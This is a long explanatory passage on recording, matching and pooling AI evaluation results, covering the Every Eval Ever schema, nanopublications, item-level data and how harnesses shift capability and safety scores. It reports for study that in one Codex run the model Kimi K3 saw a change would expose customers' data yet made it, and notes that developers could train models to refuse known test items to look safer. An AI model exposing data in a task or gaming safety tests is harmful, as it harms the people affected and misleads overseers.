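  "evaluation_timestamp": "1788393600",
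  "retrieved_timestamp": "1788998400",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Developer A",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "Harness H", "version": "3.2"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "developer-a/model-a-1.1",
    "additional_details": {"training": "method T, applied to 1.0"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
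    "evaluation_name": "Harmful Requests, version 1",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "llm_scoring": {"judge": "Judge J, version 2", "rules": "R"}
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.05,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.011, "n_samples": 400},
      "details": {"compliant_answers": 20}
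    },
    "generation_config": {
      "temperature": 0,
      "additional_details": {
        "system_prompt": "none",
        "safeguards": "none outside the model"
      }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "path": "run-2_samples.jsonl",
    "rows": 400
  }
}
```

The two timestamps count seconds since the start of 1970 and correspond to 3 and 10 September 2026.

Most of these facts also appear in the nanopublication, but the JSON record describes a run, which can include several measurements. If Developer A had also measured how often the model lectured the user, it could add that as a second entry under `evaluation_results`, with the same model and harness. The nanopublication contains one claim, signed by a named employee, that Model A complies with 5% of these requests under these conditions. The second measurement would need its own nanopublication. The claim that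 method T halved the compliance rate depends on two runs, so it doesn't fit in the record of either one.

The two files also differ in how they protect their content against changes. An Every Eval Ever file has a random identifier as its name, so the name cannot be used to check whether someone has altered the file. The project's rules forbid changes to accepted records, and the link to the item file can include a hash of that file. A nanopublication's Trusty URI contains a hash that covers the whole record.

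### What the database contains

On 4 May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. EvalEval's undated guide, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, gives a figure of about 229,000 results, so it probably relies on the same count. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running all these tests would cost roughly $221,000 at mid-range prices. They call this estimate conservative because it assumes 1,000 short questions per test and excludes agents, which cost far more to run.

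About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Hugging Face supplied another 12%, or 27,444 results, which matches six tests for each of 4,574 models on the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, the two testing companies that handled Claude Fable 5's refusals differently, contributed about 3.6% each. The database therefore consists mostly of copied scores, and relatively few come with the log of a run.

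The most common tests are general capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. None of the 25 most common is a dedicated safety test. The closest is RewardBench, which tests models that grade other models' answers and includes a safety category. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had the most results, with 4,443. A researcher comparing how late-2026 models respond to harmful requests would find the format more useful than the May collection.

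### Problems that reviewers found

As of July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 and no resolved ones. The comments are unsigned, so outsiders can't tell which replies come from maintainers.

The current version of the schema assumes that each result comes from a single model. One reviewer asked how it would handle systems that involve several models, such as a router that passes each question to whichever model suits it, and was told that support will come when the schema becomes more modular. The assumption already causes problems for safety results. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the score combined answers from both models, but the record has only one model block. A contributor can explain the switch in `additional_details`, but a program that reads only the named fields will attribute every answer to Fable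 5.

Another reviewer pointed out that the database records scores for a whole suite of tests in the same way as scores for individual tests. For example, HELM's "mean win rate" across its benchmarks has the same structure as the individual benchmark scores, so the reviewer's software had to guess which was which. Someone replied that every score is an aggregate unless it describes a single item. A third comment clarified the distinction using Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual test with a score for each language and an average over all of them, and suggested nesting the scores instead of adding a flag. Until the schema distinguishes the two kinds of score, anyone who pools the entries could count the same answers twice.

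People also disagreed about what to enter when an evaluator hasn't used a standard harness. One person proposed "custom" and another agreed, but a third preferred "unknown" with better documentation. "Custom" should mean that the developer built its own software and could describe it if asked, and "unknown" that the contributor had no information. Developers run many safety tests on in-house software, so merging the two would hide a useful fact.

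Several comments concerned the field that records the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, which leaves out whoever made the test. One commenter asked how to record a case where OpenAI fills all three roles, as it does with its own set of difficult conversations. The field has also caused errors with LLM Stats, a website that gathers other people's scores. A proposed fix, still open in mid-July, would determine the relationship from the original evaluator and list LLM Stats only as the aggregator.

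A further comment was that records don't identify who submitted them and should include that person's name and contact details. According to the reply, a future version will require this. Nanopublications, an older format, already identify their creators.

### The case for releasing every item

In Every Eval Ever, the file of item-level data is optional. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing such data should be the norm wherever law and ethics allow. The harness already produces each item's content, test conditions, answer and score, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing an average. Without them, readers can't find out whether the test measured what its name suggests.

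To show that such releases are practical, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each entry is a test item, with the models' responses beneath it and the scores beneath each response, which is the reverse of Every Eval Ever's structure. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, which would expose differences like those between the three versions of MMLU. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset. The two projects collaborate, and Every Eval Ever is importing OpenEval's data.

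The paper uses two standard statistics from educational testing to find weak items. Suppose M models take a test, and x_im is model m's score on item i, from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty index is the average score:

p_i = (x_i1 + x_i2 + … + x_iM) / M

A higher value, confusingly, means an easier item. The item's discrimination is the correlation between the models' scores on that item and their total scores on all the others:

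r_i = corr(x_im, total of model m on every item except i)

r_i is high when strong models tend to get an item right and weak ones tend to get it wrong. A value near or below zero suggests an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key, or an item that measures something else.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, but on two others, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. They also examined 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, as its designers intended, but many of its items had become very easy. Adding 50 more models hardly changed the estimates, but the models aren't independent because many share training data or ancestor models.

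The same statistics would help with safety tests. An item with negative discrimination would be a request that otherwise safe models tend to fail, and the first thing to check would be whether the judge graded it correctly.

A more striking example comes from bAbI Task 15, an older test of basic deduction. One item says which animal sheep, cats and wolves each fear, states that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items by which models got them right and found that the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. These groupings, which an average score cannot show, suggest that part of a model's score depends on which animal it tends to name, for instance because it associates wolves with fear, rather than on its ability to deduce.

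The main benefit for combining results across developers is that outsiders can redo the scoring. Another evaluator with Developer A's 400 answers could apply its own judge, count partial answers differently, or restrict the comparison to requests that both companies used, none of which is possible with only the 5% average.

One objection to publishing test items is that they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has seen them. A developer could also train its model to refuse the exact requests in a safety test, making it look safer than it is. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out items more easily when they know what to look for, and that outsiders can use the models' responses to investigate suspicious results. They also propose holding back some items, giving access only to registered researchers, or delaying release. They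 admit that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work. Filtering also helps only if the developer wants to do it, so safety tests seem to need at least a set of held-back items.

The other objection is the work involved. Evaluators have to convert, check and upload their existing answers, though they don't need to run anything again. Shared converters reduce this work. The paper also concedes that a common archive still needs steady funding for storage, corrections and help for contributors.

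### Neighbouring formats

Several other formats store part of the same information. Applied to Developer A's test, they would divide the work like this:

| Format | What one file describes | For Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | a dataset | the 400 requests, their origin and terms of use |
| Inspect log | everything the harness did in one run | the prompts, calls, answers, scores and corrections |
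| Every Eval Ever | one run, in a common format | the settings, judge and 5% rate, with a link to the items |
| OpenEval | one test item | a single request, with every model's answer to it |
| Hugging Face Community Evals | one score on a model's page | the 5% rate and the name of the test |
| Nanopublication | one claim | the signed statement of the 5% rate and its origin |

Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is by far the most widely used. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant descriptions. Version 1.1 can record how each file or entry in a dataset was derived from earlier ones and who was responsible. It can also state permitted uses, such as research only, in a form that a program can check. This would suit a set of harmful requests, which its owner may want to share only under certain conditions. But Croissant describes the questions in an evaluation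 and does not record how models answered them.

Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026, puts scores on the pages where people look for models. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes the format, a short text file in the model's folder on the site. Only the dataset, task and value are required. A date, source, notes and proof of verification are optional, and the site uses the upload time if the date is missing. The format has no field for the scale or for whether lower is better. The documentation's examples include scores of 20.90 and 0.412, and readers have to work out that the first is a percentage and the second a fraction.

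EvalEval has a tool that produces these short files from Every Eval Ever records, so far for four capability benchmarks. It copies the dataset, task, score and date and adds a link to the full record. Only the full record includes the harness and judge, so a program that gathers just the short files will miss them. Anyone can propose a score for any model on the site, but the process has a serious weakness for unfavourable safety results because, as EvalEval notes, the model's owner can close the proposal or hide the result.

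Both projects mark some results as "verified", but they mean different things by it. Hugging Face's badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, the coalition's mark means that the data came through the organisation's own account. If Developer A submitted its 5% result that way, EvalEval would mark it as verified even if no one outside Developer A had checked the test.

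## Recognising the same model, benchmark and result across sources

Before combining two records, an analyst has to know whether they describe the same model and the same test, and whether they report two results or one result twice. Names alone often aren't enough to tell. Batzner and colleagues list the models with the most results, and "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 while "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Combined, the two spellings would be second, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. The database's total of 22,235 models therefore probably includes some models more than once.

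### Matching names to models

Evaluation Cards, the reporting project by Reuel and colleagues, takes its results from Every Eval Ever and tries to clean up the names. Its software keeps a table of aliases, which links the various spellings of each model, benchmark and metric to one stable identifier. For each name in a new record, the software goes through these steps and stops at the first match:

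1. It looks for the exact name in the table.
2. It puts the name in lower case, ignores the punctuation and looks again, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" all match.
3. It removes a few known endings and looks again. For models, these endings mark upload formats and quantised versions, which are compressed copies of a model.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review.

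The list of endings is short because different models can share most of a name. Even a correct match can lose information, since a quantised copy may perform worse than the original.

The software stores a model's version separately from its name. It files `openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20` under `openai/gpt-4o`, with the date in one field and the original string in another, so a reader can look up GPT-4o in general or one snapshot of it. Similarly, "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" would all belong under GPT-4, but only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a version. Results without a version can still be used to count how often people test GPT-4, but not to find out whether a safety score rose between two versions. No matching software can recover a version that the evaluator left out.

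Reuel and colleagues checked their software's matches by hand on random samples of 200 models, 200 benchmarks and 200 metrics. The software was right for 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. (None of these percentages gives a whole number out of 200, so the actual sample sizes were probably slightly different.) The team had refined its matching rules on the same collection, so the software would probably do worse on a new source with unfamiliar names. The matches for models are also less useful for safety work than the 98.3% suggests, because a correct match to GPT-4o can still leave the snapshot unknown.

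A result needs all three matches to be right. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 66% of the time:

0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 ≈ 0.66

The true error rate could well be higher, since common names are probably easier to match than rare ones. Even a rate near this is too high for an analyst to pool results without checking the matches by hand.

If the software wrongly merges two different tests, their scores look like a disagreement between evaluators, and if it splits one test into two, nobody notices that two evaluators ran it. One of the paper's examples of disagreement may come from wrongly merging different models. On MMLU-Pro, "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% when evaluated by Hugging Face and 61.8% when evaluated by Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

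### The five levels of a benchmark score

Benchmarks are hard to match partly because a name like "MATH" can mean a group of tests, a single test or part of one. Reuel and colleagues therefore give every score a path with five levels. Their example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH":

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
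| Composite | a named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | a part of the benchmark, such as a subject or language | advanced math |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

Two scores are comparable only if their benchmark, split and metric match. They can come from different composites, and some benchmarks don't belong to one. Another evaluator's accuracy on all of MATH-500 would have the same family, benchmark and metric as this score but would not measure the same thing, because it would cover more than the advanced-math split. The splits of a safety test would often be kinds of harm. For instance, Anthropic's harmful-request test could have a split for each of its 16 policy areas.

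The path still omits details that affect the score. An appendix to the same paper gives Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%, not 99.4%, and LLM Stats has 84.7%. GPT-5 has several reasoning settings, and the path has no level for them, so the two Artificial Analysis figures may come from different settings. Two scores with the same path are therefore worth comparing, but the analyst still has to compare their settings too.

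Reviewers of Every Eval Ever pointed out that the database stores averages in the same way as individual scores, and the levels do help with this. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and a "Mean score" of 0.634. Evaluation Cards splits the record into six results and marks the mean as a summary. It shows the mean on the HELM suite's page but excludes it from averages across the collection, so the five scores don't count twice. It also keeps HELM's metric name for MMLU-Pro, "COT correct", which means accuracy when the model reasons step by step. Renaming the metric "accuracy" would have produced more matches, but some would have been misleading.

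### What each kind of identifier can show

An analyst also has to recognise individual runs and test items. Evaluation records use three kinds of identifier for this:

| Identifier | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | the name of a run's file in Every Eval Ever | that two records are separate files | whether both files describe the same run, or whether someone has altered one |
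| Computed from content | a hash of an item's prompt and reference answer | that two sources used exactly the same item, even in a different order | whether two slightly different texts ask the same question |
| Position in a list | "item 17" | which item it is, if the list never changes | whether the list has changed |

Positions are the riskiest of the three because they can match when the items don't. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran one HELM test, all 1,000 position numbers matched those in the published results, but the hashes showed that none of the questions did.

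Hashes can fail to match the same question across sources. For HELM results, the hash covers the whole prompt as the model received it. If one harness puts the word "Choices" before the options and another doesn't, the same MMLU question gets two hashes. Hashing only the question would fix this if both sources store it separately from the prompt.

Batzner and colleagues chose random identifiers for runs because no fixed list of settings reliably distinguishes one run from another. If the database computed the identifier from the model, the test and the temperature, two runs with different system prompts would get the same identifier, and one could overwrite the other. Random identifiers keep both runs, but whoever analyses the data has to find the duplicates.

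### Copies and repeated runs

Suppose four leaderboards copy Developer A's result of 20 compliant answers out of 400. The database now has four more records but no new evidence. An analyst who mistook the four copies for separate runs would pool them as 80 out of 1,600. The rate would still be 5%, but its standard error would fall from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.5, so the estimate would look twice as precise as it is.

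If Developer A reruns the test and gets 20 out of 400 again, the second result is new evidence, even though the two records may differ only in their dates and file names. Readers can use it to judge how consistently the model answers these requests, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer others.

Copying is common. Most of the results in Every Eval Ever come from papers and leaderboards, and developers often copy rivals' scores into their own system cards. The database's validation software flags two records with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator as likely duplicates but accepts both. This rule is bad at telling copies from repeated runs. It would flag Developer A's second run, which is real evidence, and would miss the four copies if contributors entered each leaderboard as the evaluator, an easy mistake with aggregators like LLM Stats.

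Item-level data gives a better test. At a temperature well above zero, two separate runs would almost never produce the same 400 answers word for word, so identical answers point to a copy. At temperature zero, identical answers are weaker evidence. Comparing hashes of the item files can miss copies, because every line of an Every Eval Ever item file repeats the run's identifier, which normally includes the record's creation time. Two people who convert the same log at different times will therefore get different hashes.

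The simplest solution is for each record to cite the original log, ideally by Trusty URI. Two records that cite the same log describe the same run, whatever else differs. A leaderboard that has only the published score could cite Developer A's record instead.

### One assertion, several sources

A nanopublication keeps an assertion separate from its provenance, so many nanopublications can contain the same assertion, each with its own provenance. *FAIR Science for Social Machines* (Mons, 2019) calls the shared assertion a cardinal assertion, which exists only once, though thousands of nanopublications may repeat it. The four leaderboards could each publish a nanopublication of Developer A's result, and a program could group them under one cardinal assertion.

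Several nanopublications in such a group may report the same run, so a program would count the different runs to find the number of independent results. The invented nanopublication of Developer A's result includes "run 2" in its assertion. A copy would include the same identifier, while an outside evaluator who repeated the test would give a different one. To check whether the outside evaluator's result agrees with Developer A's, the program would ignore the run identifiers and compare the rest of the assertions. If publishers leave the run out of the assertion, the program has to look for it in the provenance, which may list only a leaderboard.

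A claim such as "method T reduces compliance with harmful requests" may rest on results from four evaluators. A nanopublication's provenance graph can link to any number of sources, but the format has no standard way to record which ones support the assertion and which conflict with it. Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions*, argue that the standard format suits only assertions from a single source, which overstates the problem a little. They add an optional graph, called knowledge provenance, to record supporting and conflicting sources, and leave the rest of the nanopublication's content unchanged.

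In *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues develop the idea further with an example from cancer research. The assertion is that the gene ANP32A suppresses tumours in pancreatic cancer. The added graph links it to three supporting sentences and one conflicting sentence from the scientific literature. It also gives a probability of 0.75 that the assertion is true, estimated by the software that extracted it. The team has published 197,511 assertions in this form, including 41,339 that the software classifies as unreliable because the evidence conflicts.

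The claim about method T could have a similar graph, with three runs that support it and one that conflicts with it. A reader would then see the unfavourable run, which an average could hide.

The cancer example also shows how such a list can mislead. Its entries are sentences, and the underlying database has 1,037,845 sentences from 251,038 articles, or about four per article, so several supporting sentences may come from one study. In the ANP32A example, the supposedly conflicting sentence reports that the gene's protein inhibits the growth of pancreatic cancer cells, as a tumour suppressor should. One of the supporting sentences reports the same finding. For AI evaluations, the graph should list runs instead of mentions of runs, so someone has to remove repeated mentions first.

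The extension can also record how likely outsiders think an assertion is to be true. Menotti and colleagues tried this with three language models. For an assertion about ANP32A, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini both estimated a probability of 0.1, while Llama 3.1 405B estimated 0.8. The researchers checked the assertion themselves and found it highly reliable. Across 200 assertions they checked by hand, Llama's estimates were acceptable in 76% of cases, DeepSeek's in 75% and GPT-4o mini's in 58%. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. A probability attached to a safety claim is of little use unless the record also includes who estimated it and how.

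### Correcting a record that cannot change

Every Eval Ever forbids edits to the results in accepted records because earlier analyses may depend on them. Batzner and colleagues propose ways to deal with errors anyway. When they wrote, nobody had yet disputed a contribution, so the process is untested. Applied to Developer A's 5% result, it might work like this:

| Problem | Response | What someone pooling results could do |
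|---|---|---|
| The record misspells the model's name. | **Correction:** a new record supersedes the old one, and each links to the other. | Use only the new record. |
| The log came from a different model. | **Retraction:** the record stays, with a flag and a reason. | Leave the record out. |
| An outsider argues that the judge was too lenient. | **Dispute:** the record stays, with a flag and a link to the discussion. | Analyse the data with and without the record. |

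Every Eval Ever's maintainers mark a record as superseded or retracted by adding a note to the old file. The file's name is random, so it stays valid after the edit. A nanopublication needs a separate record, because any addition would change its hash. Readers can miss either kind of notice. Someone who downloaded the Every Eval Ever file last year won't see a note added this year, and someone with a copy of a nanopublication has to query the network for later records about it.

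The schema also needs to support the proposal's notes about superseding records and retractions. Version 0.2.2 has no top-level field for either and rejects any top-level field it doesn't define, so maintainers would have to put these notes in the free-form details, as the proposal already does for disputes. A program that reads only the named fields would then pool retracted results with the rest.

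Copies make this worse because, if Developer A retracts its result, the four leaderboard records stay in the database without a flag unless they link to the original.

Batzner and colleagues work through an imagined dispute over an agent's score. A contributor copies the score from a public leaderboard, and the record passes validation. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the harness and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the record because it shows the score listed on the leaderboard at the time. Both sides agree on the facts in the record, so checking it against the schema can't settle the dispute. Without deciding which run is right, the maintainers keep the record, mark it as disputed with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to submit a new result from the current harness.

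This seems sensible because each score describes the agent under a different version of the harness, so the new result would not be a correction of the old one. An analyst can choose the version that suits the question, or compare the two scores to see how much the harness affects them.

The example is unusual because the developers object to a score for being too high. With safety results, a developer would more often object to a score that makes its model look dangerous. A dispute flag is easy to request, so an analyst who left out every disputed record would let developers remove unfavourable results. Reporting the pooled estimate with and without the disputed records avoids this, as long as the flag also identifies who raised the dispute and why.

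### Hosted models that change under the same name

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can hash the files to check whether two evaluators had the same ones. If a model runs only on a company's servers, outsiders have to rely on the model's name.

The contributor guide for Every Eval Ever asks for the exact model name used in the API. Some of its examples include a date, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, but others don't, such as `gemini-2.5-pro`. A provider can change the model behind an undated name. Two records from different months could then have the same model name, benchmark, harness and settings but describe different models. If their scores differed, an analyst might blame chance or the harness.

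An alias table with one identifier per name can't represent a name whose correct identifier changes over time. It would need entries such as "from 1 March to 14 June, this name meant snapshot X". Menotti and colleagues draw on earlier research into facts that hold only for a certain period, which attaches a start and an end to each statement. The same approach would work for model names, but only the provider could reliably supply the dates.

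Analysts would also need to know when each test took place. Every Eval Ever makes that date optional, so a score copied today from a two-year-old paper may carry only today's date. Records of hosted models would be much more useful if the test date were required.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty about which model they tested. Some APIs return a more exact model name with each answer, which the evaluator can save. An evaluator can also send the same prompts every week and check whether the answers shift. This would probably reveal a large change in the model, but a small one could go unnoticed because answers vary even when the model stays the same.

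Even a dated name identifies only the model. A provider can change the safeguards or serving software around it, and most records in Every Eval Ever don't identify the platform. For safety results, an analyst should therefore treat two records with the same undated name as results for the same product, and assume the model was also the same only if the provider confirms it or the tests were close together in time.

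## How undisclosed harnesses, prompts and model versions change results

After matching two records to the same model and test, an analyst needs to compare the conditions of the two runs, but published results seldom include them. Reuel and colleagues audited 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For most tests this is just the temperature and the token limit, but tests of agents also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

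At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the plan or the limits. This test is lenient, since a result could pass even if its system prompt, judge or random seed was missing.

The audit also compared developers with third parties on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields and the third parties' records had 16.6%. The audit covers database records, not the original documents, so a temperature setting given in a system card's footnote counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The 0.0% figure is therefore a fair measure of what a program can read, but it may understate what developers have published.

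Batzner and colleagues counted how often the fields of Every Eval Ever contain a value. They calculated the rate for each of the 31 reporting formats in the database and averaged the rates:

| Field | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or dataset of the test | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
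| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

These averages overstate the quality of the database's records, because they give a small format with good records the same weight as a huge one with poor records. If every result counts equally, the platform's 27% falls to about 2%.

Missing settings would matter less if evaluators usually got the same scores, but there are few chances to check. Only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Among the other 1.8%, about 900 pairs, Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of the groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

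The gap probably comes from the denominators. Two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark but report different metrics, which leaves no scores to compare. If most of the 900 pairs are like this, they can't show a disagreement but still count in the denominator of the 7.2%. That rate implies about 65 pairs with a disagreement, which could contain all 94 groups because one pair can have several metrics.

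The 51.9% is the more useful figure for judging how often two evaluators agree, but it comes from a small and unusual sample. Some of the disagreements may be matching errors, like the two "Llama 3.2" scores that probably came from different models. Chance can also push differences past the threshold. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, two runs on separate samples of 100 questions will differ by more than five points almost half the time. Measuring how much the undisclosed settings matter requires changing one of them while keeping the rest fixed.

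### One model in several harnesses

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce a published scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's code, and it must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team ran many models in a harness of its own, called CORE-Agent, so that differences in score would reflect the models. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran some of the same models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the Princeton team, compares the results, here in per cent:

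| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

The older Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent harness but 36 points lower in Claude Code. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model's page on the Princeton site, lists a third score for Opus 4.5, 33.3% in a general-purpose harness.

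The reversal for Opus 4.1 could easily be variation between runs of the same agent. The scores fit a test of 45 tasks, so 51% and 42% are 23 and 19 correct answers, a difference of four tasks, and the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows one run for nearly every entry. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison for the two Sonnet models has another flaw, because their CORE-Agent scores match leaderboard entries with a high reasoning setting, while the Claude Code entries don't list a setting.

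The Princeton team didn't know what caused the jump. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Other results suggest that models don't generally do better in their developer's own harness. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex seemed to beat METR's default harnesses. On CocoaBench, another agent test in the Every Eval Ever database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.0% in the open-source harness OpenClaw and 25.5% in Claude Code.

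The largest recent comparison, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), found that harnesses make little difference on average. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. In each harness, models tried each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in November 2026. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses. For the other 11, the harnesses' average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%.

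To compare the influence of models and harnesses, the team split up the variation in pass rates. Let y_mh be the pass rate of model m in harness h, ȳ_m the average for model m over the five harnesses, and ȳ the average of everything. The share of the variation due to the choice of model is

share = 5 × Σ_m (ȳ_m − ȳ)² / Σ_m Σ_h (y_mh − ȳ)²

This came to 95.7%. The harness's share was 0.36%, and the remaining 4.0% was due to chance and to effects that a harness has on only some models.

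These shares depend heavily on which models are in the comparison. ShellBench includes models with average pass rates from 18.8% to 62.5%, and with a spread that wide almost anything else looks small. Among the five best models, the harness share rises to 16.5% and the model share falls to 65.6%. Averages over models also hide large effects on single ones, as these pass rates (in per cent) show:

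| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. People who combine results from two developers are usually comparing a few strong models, so the table indicates the risk better than the 0.36% figure does.

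The harness's effect on results can also depend on the scoring rules. The restaurant task required the agent to name the files behind its recommendation. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152, and in 331 they failed solely because they didn't name the files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses.

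### Harnesses in safety tests

ShellBench also has safety criteria, such as whether the agent keeps private information out of an email. About 15.7% of all runs failed at least one safety criterion. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in this failure rate, and the choice of harness accounted for 4.7%. Among the harnesses, Claude Code had the highest average failure rate, three percentage points above Codex, which had the lowest.

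However, these criteria are a poor measure of danger. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school. Agents failed it in 79.5% of attempts, and an answer could fail simply by not mentioning the child. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks had the same weakness, so the failure rate partly measures whether the agent completed the task.

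Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, came to a different conclusion with a test that focuses on harm. Their 212 tasks ask a coding agent to do ordinary programming work that contains a danger, such as an instruction to weaken a security control. A program then checks whether the harm actually happened, for instance whether protected data is gone. Each task has a harmless twin, and a task counts towards a model's result only if the model completes the twin in all four attempts. This prevents an incompetent agent from looking safe. The table shows the harnesses with the lowest and highest rates of harm for six of the 11 models:

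| Model | Lowest rate of harm | Highest rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.8% (OpenCode) | 65.2% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) |

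GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so a difference in competence can't explain its gap of almost 49 points. No harness is safest for every model, either. Mini-SWE-agent had the lowest rate for GLM-5.3 and the highest for both Claude models. Analysts therefore can't use a standard correction to compare safety scores, even when they know the scores came from different harnesses.

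Feng and colleagues attribute some of the harm to the instructions that a harness adds. Codex's instructions include one to keep going until the request is fully resolved, which Mini-SWE-agent and Pi don't have. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 identified that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but reasoned that the harness's rules didn't allow it to ask for confirmation, and made the change. In another run under the same rules, it stopped. The team had turned off Codex's approval requests and built-in sandbox, as well as Claude Code's permission checks, so the rates don't apply to either product with its usual protections. A safety record needs to include these settings along with the harness's name and version.

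A harness can also handicap another company's model. Feng and colleagues didn't run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex because each harness drops the other family's hidden reasoning when it resends the conversation at each step. ShellBench did include these combinations, and all three of its OpenAI models had their lowest pass rates in Claude Code. Lost reasoning may be part of the cause, although Koc and colleagues didn't test for it.

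### System prompts, wording and randomness

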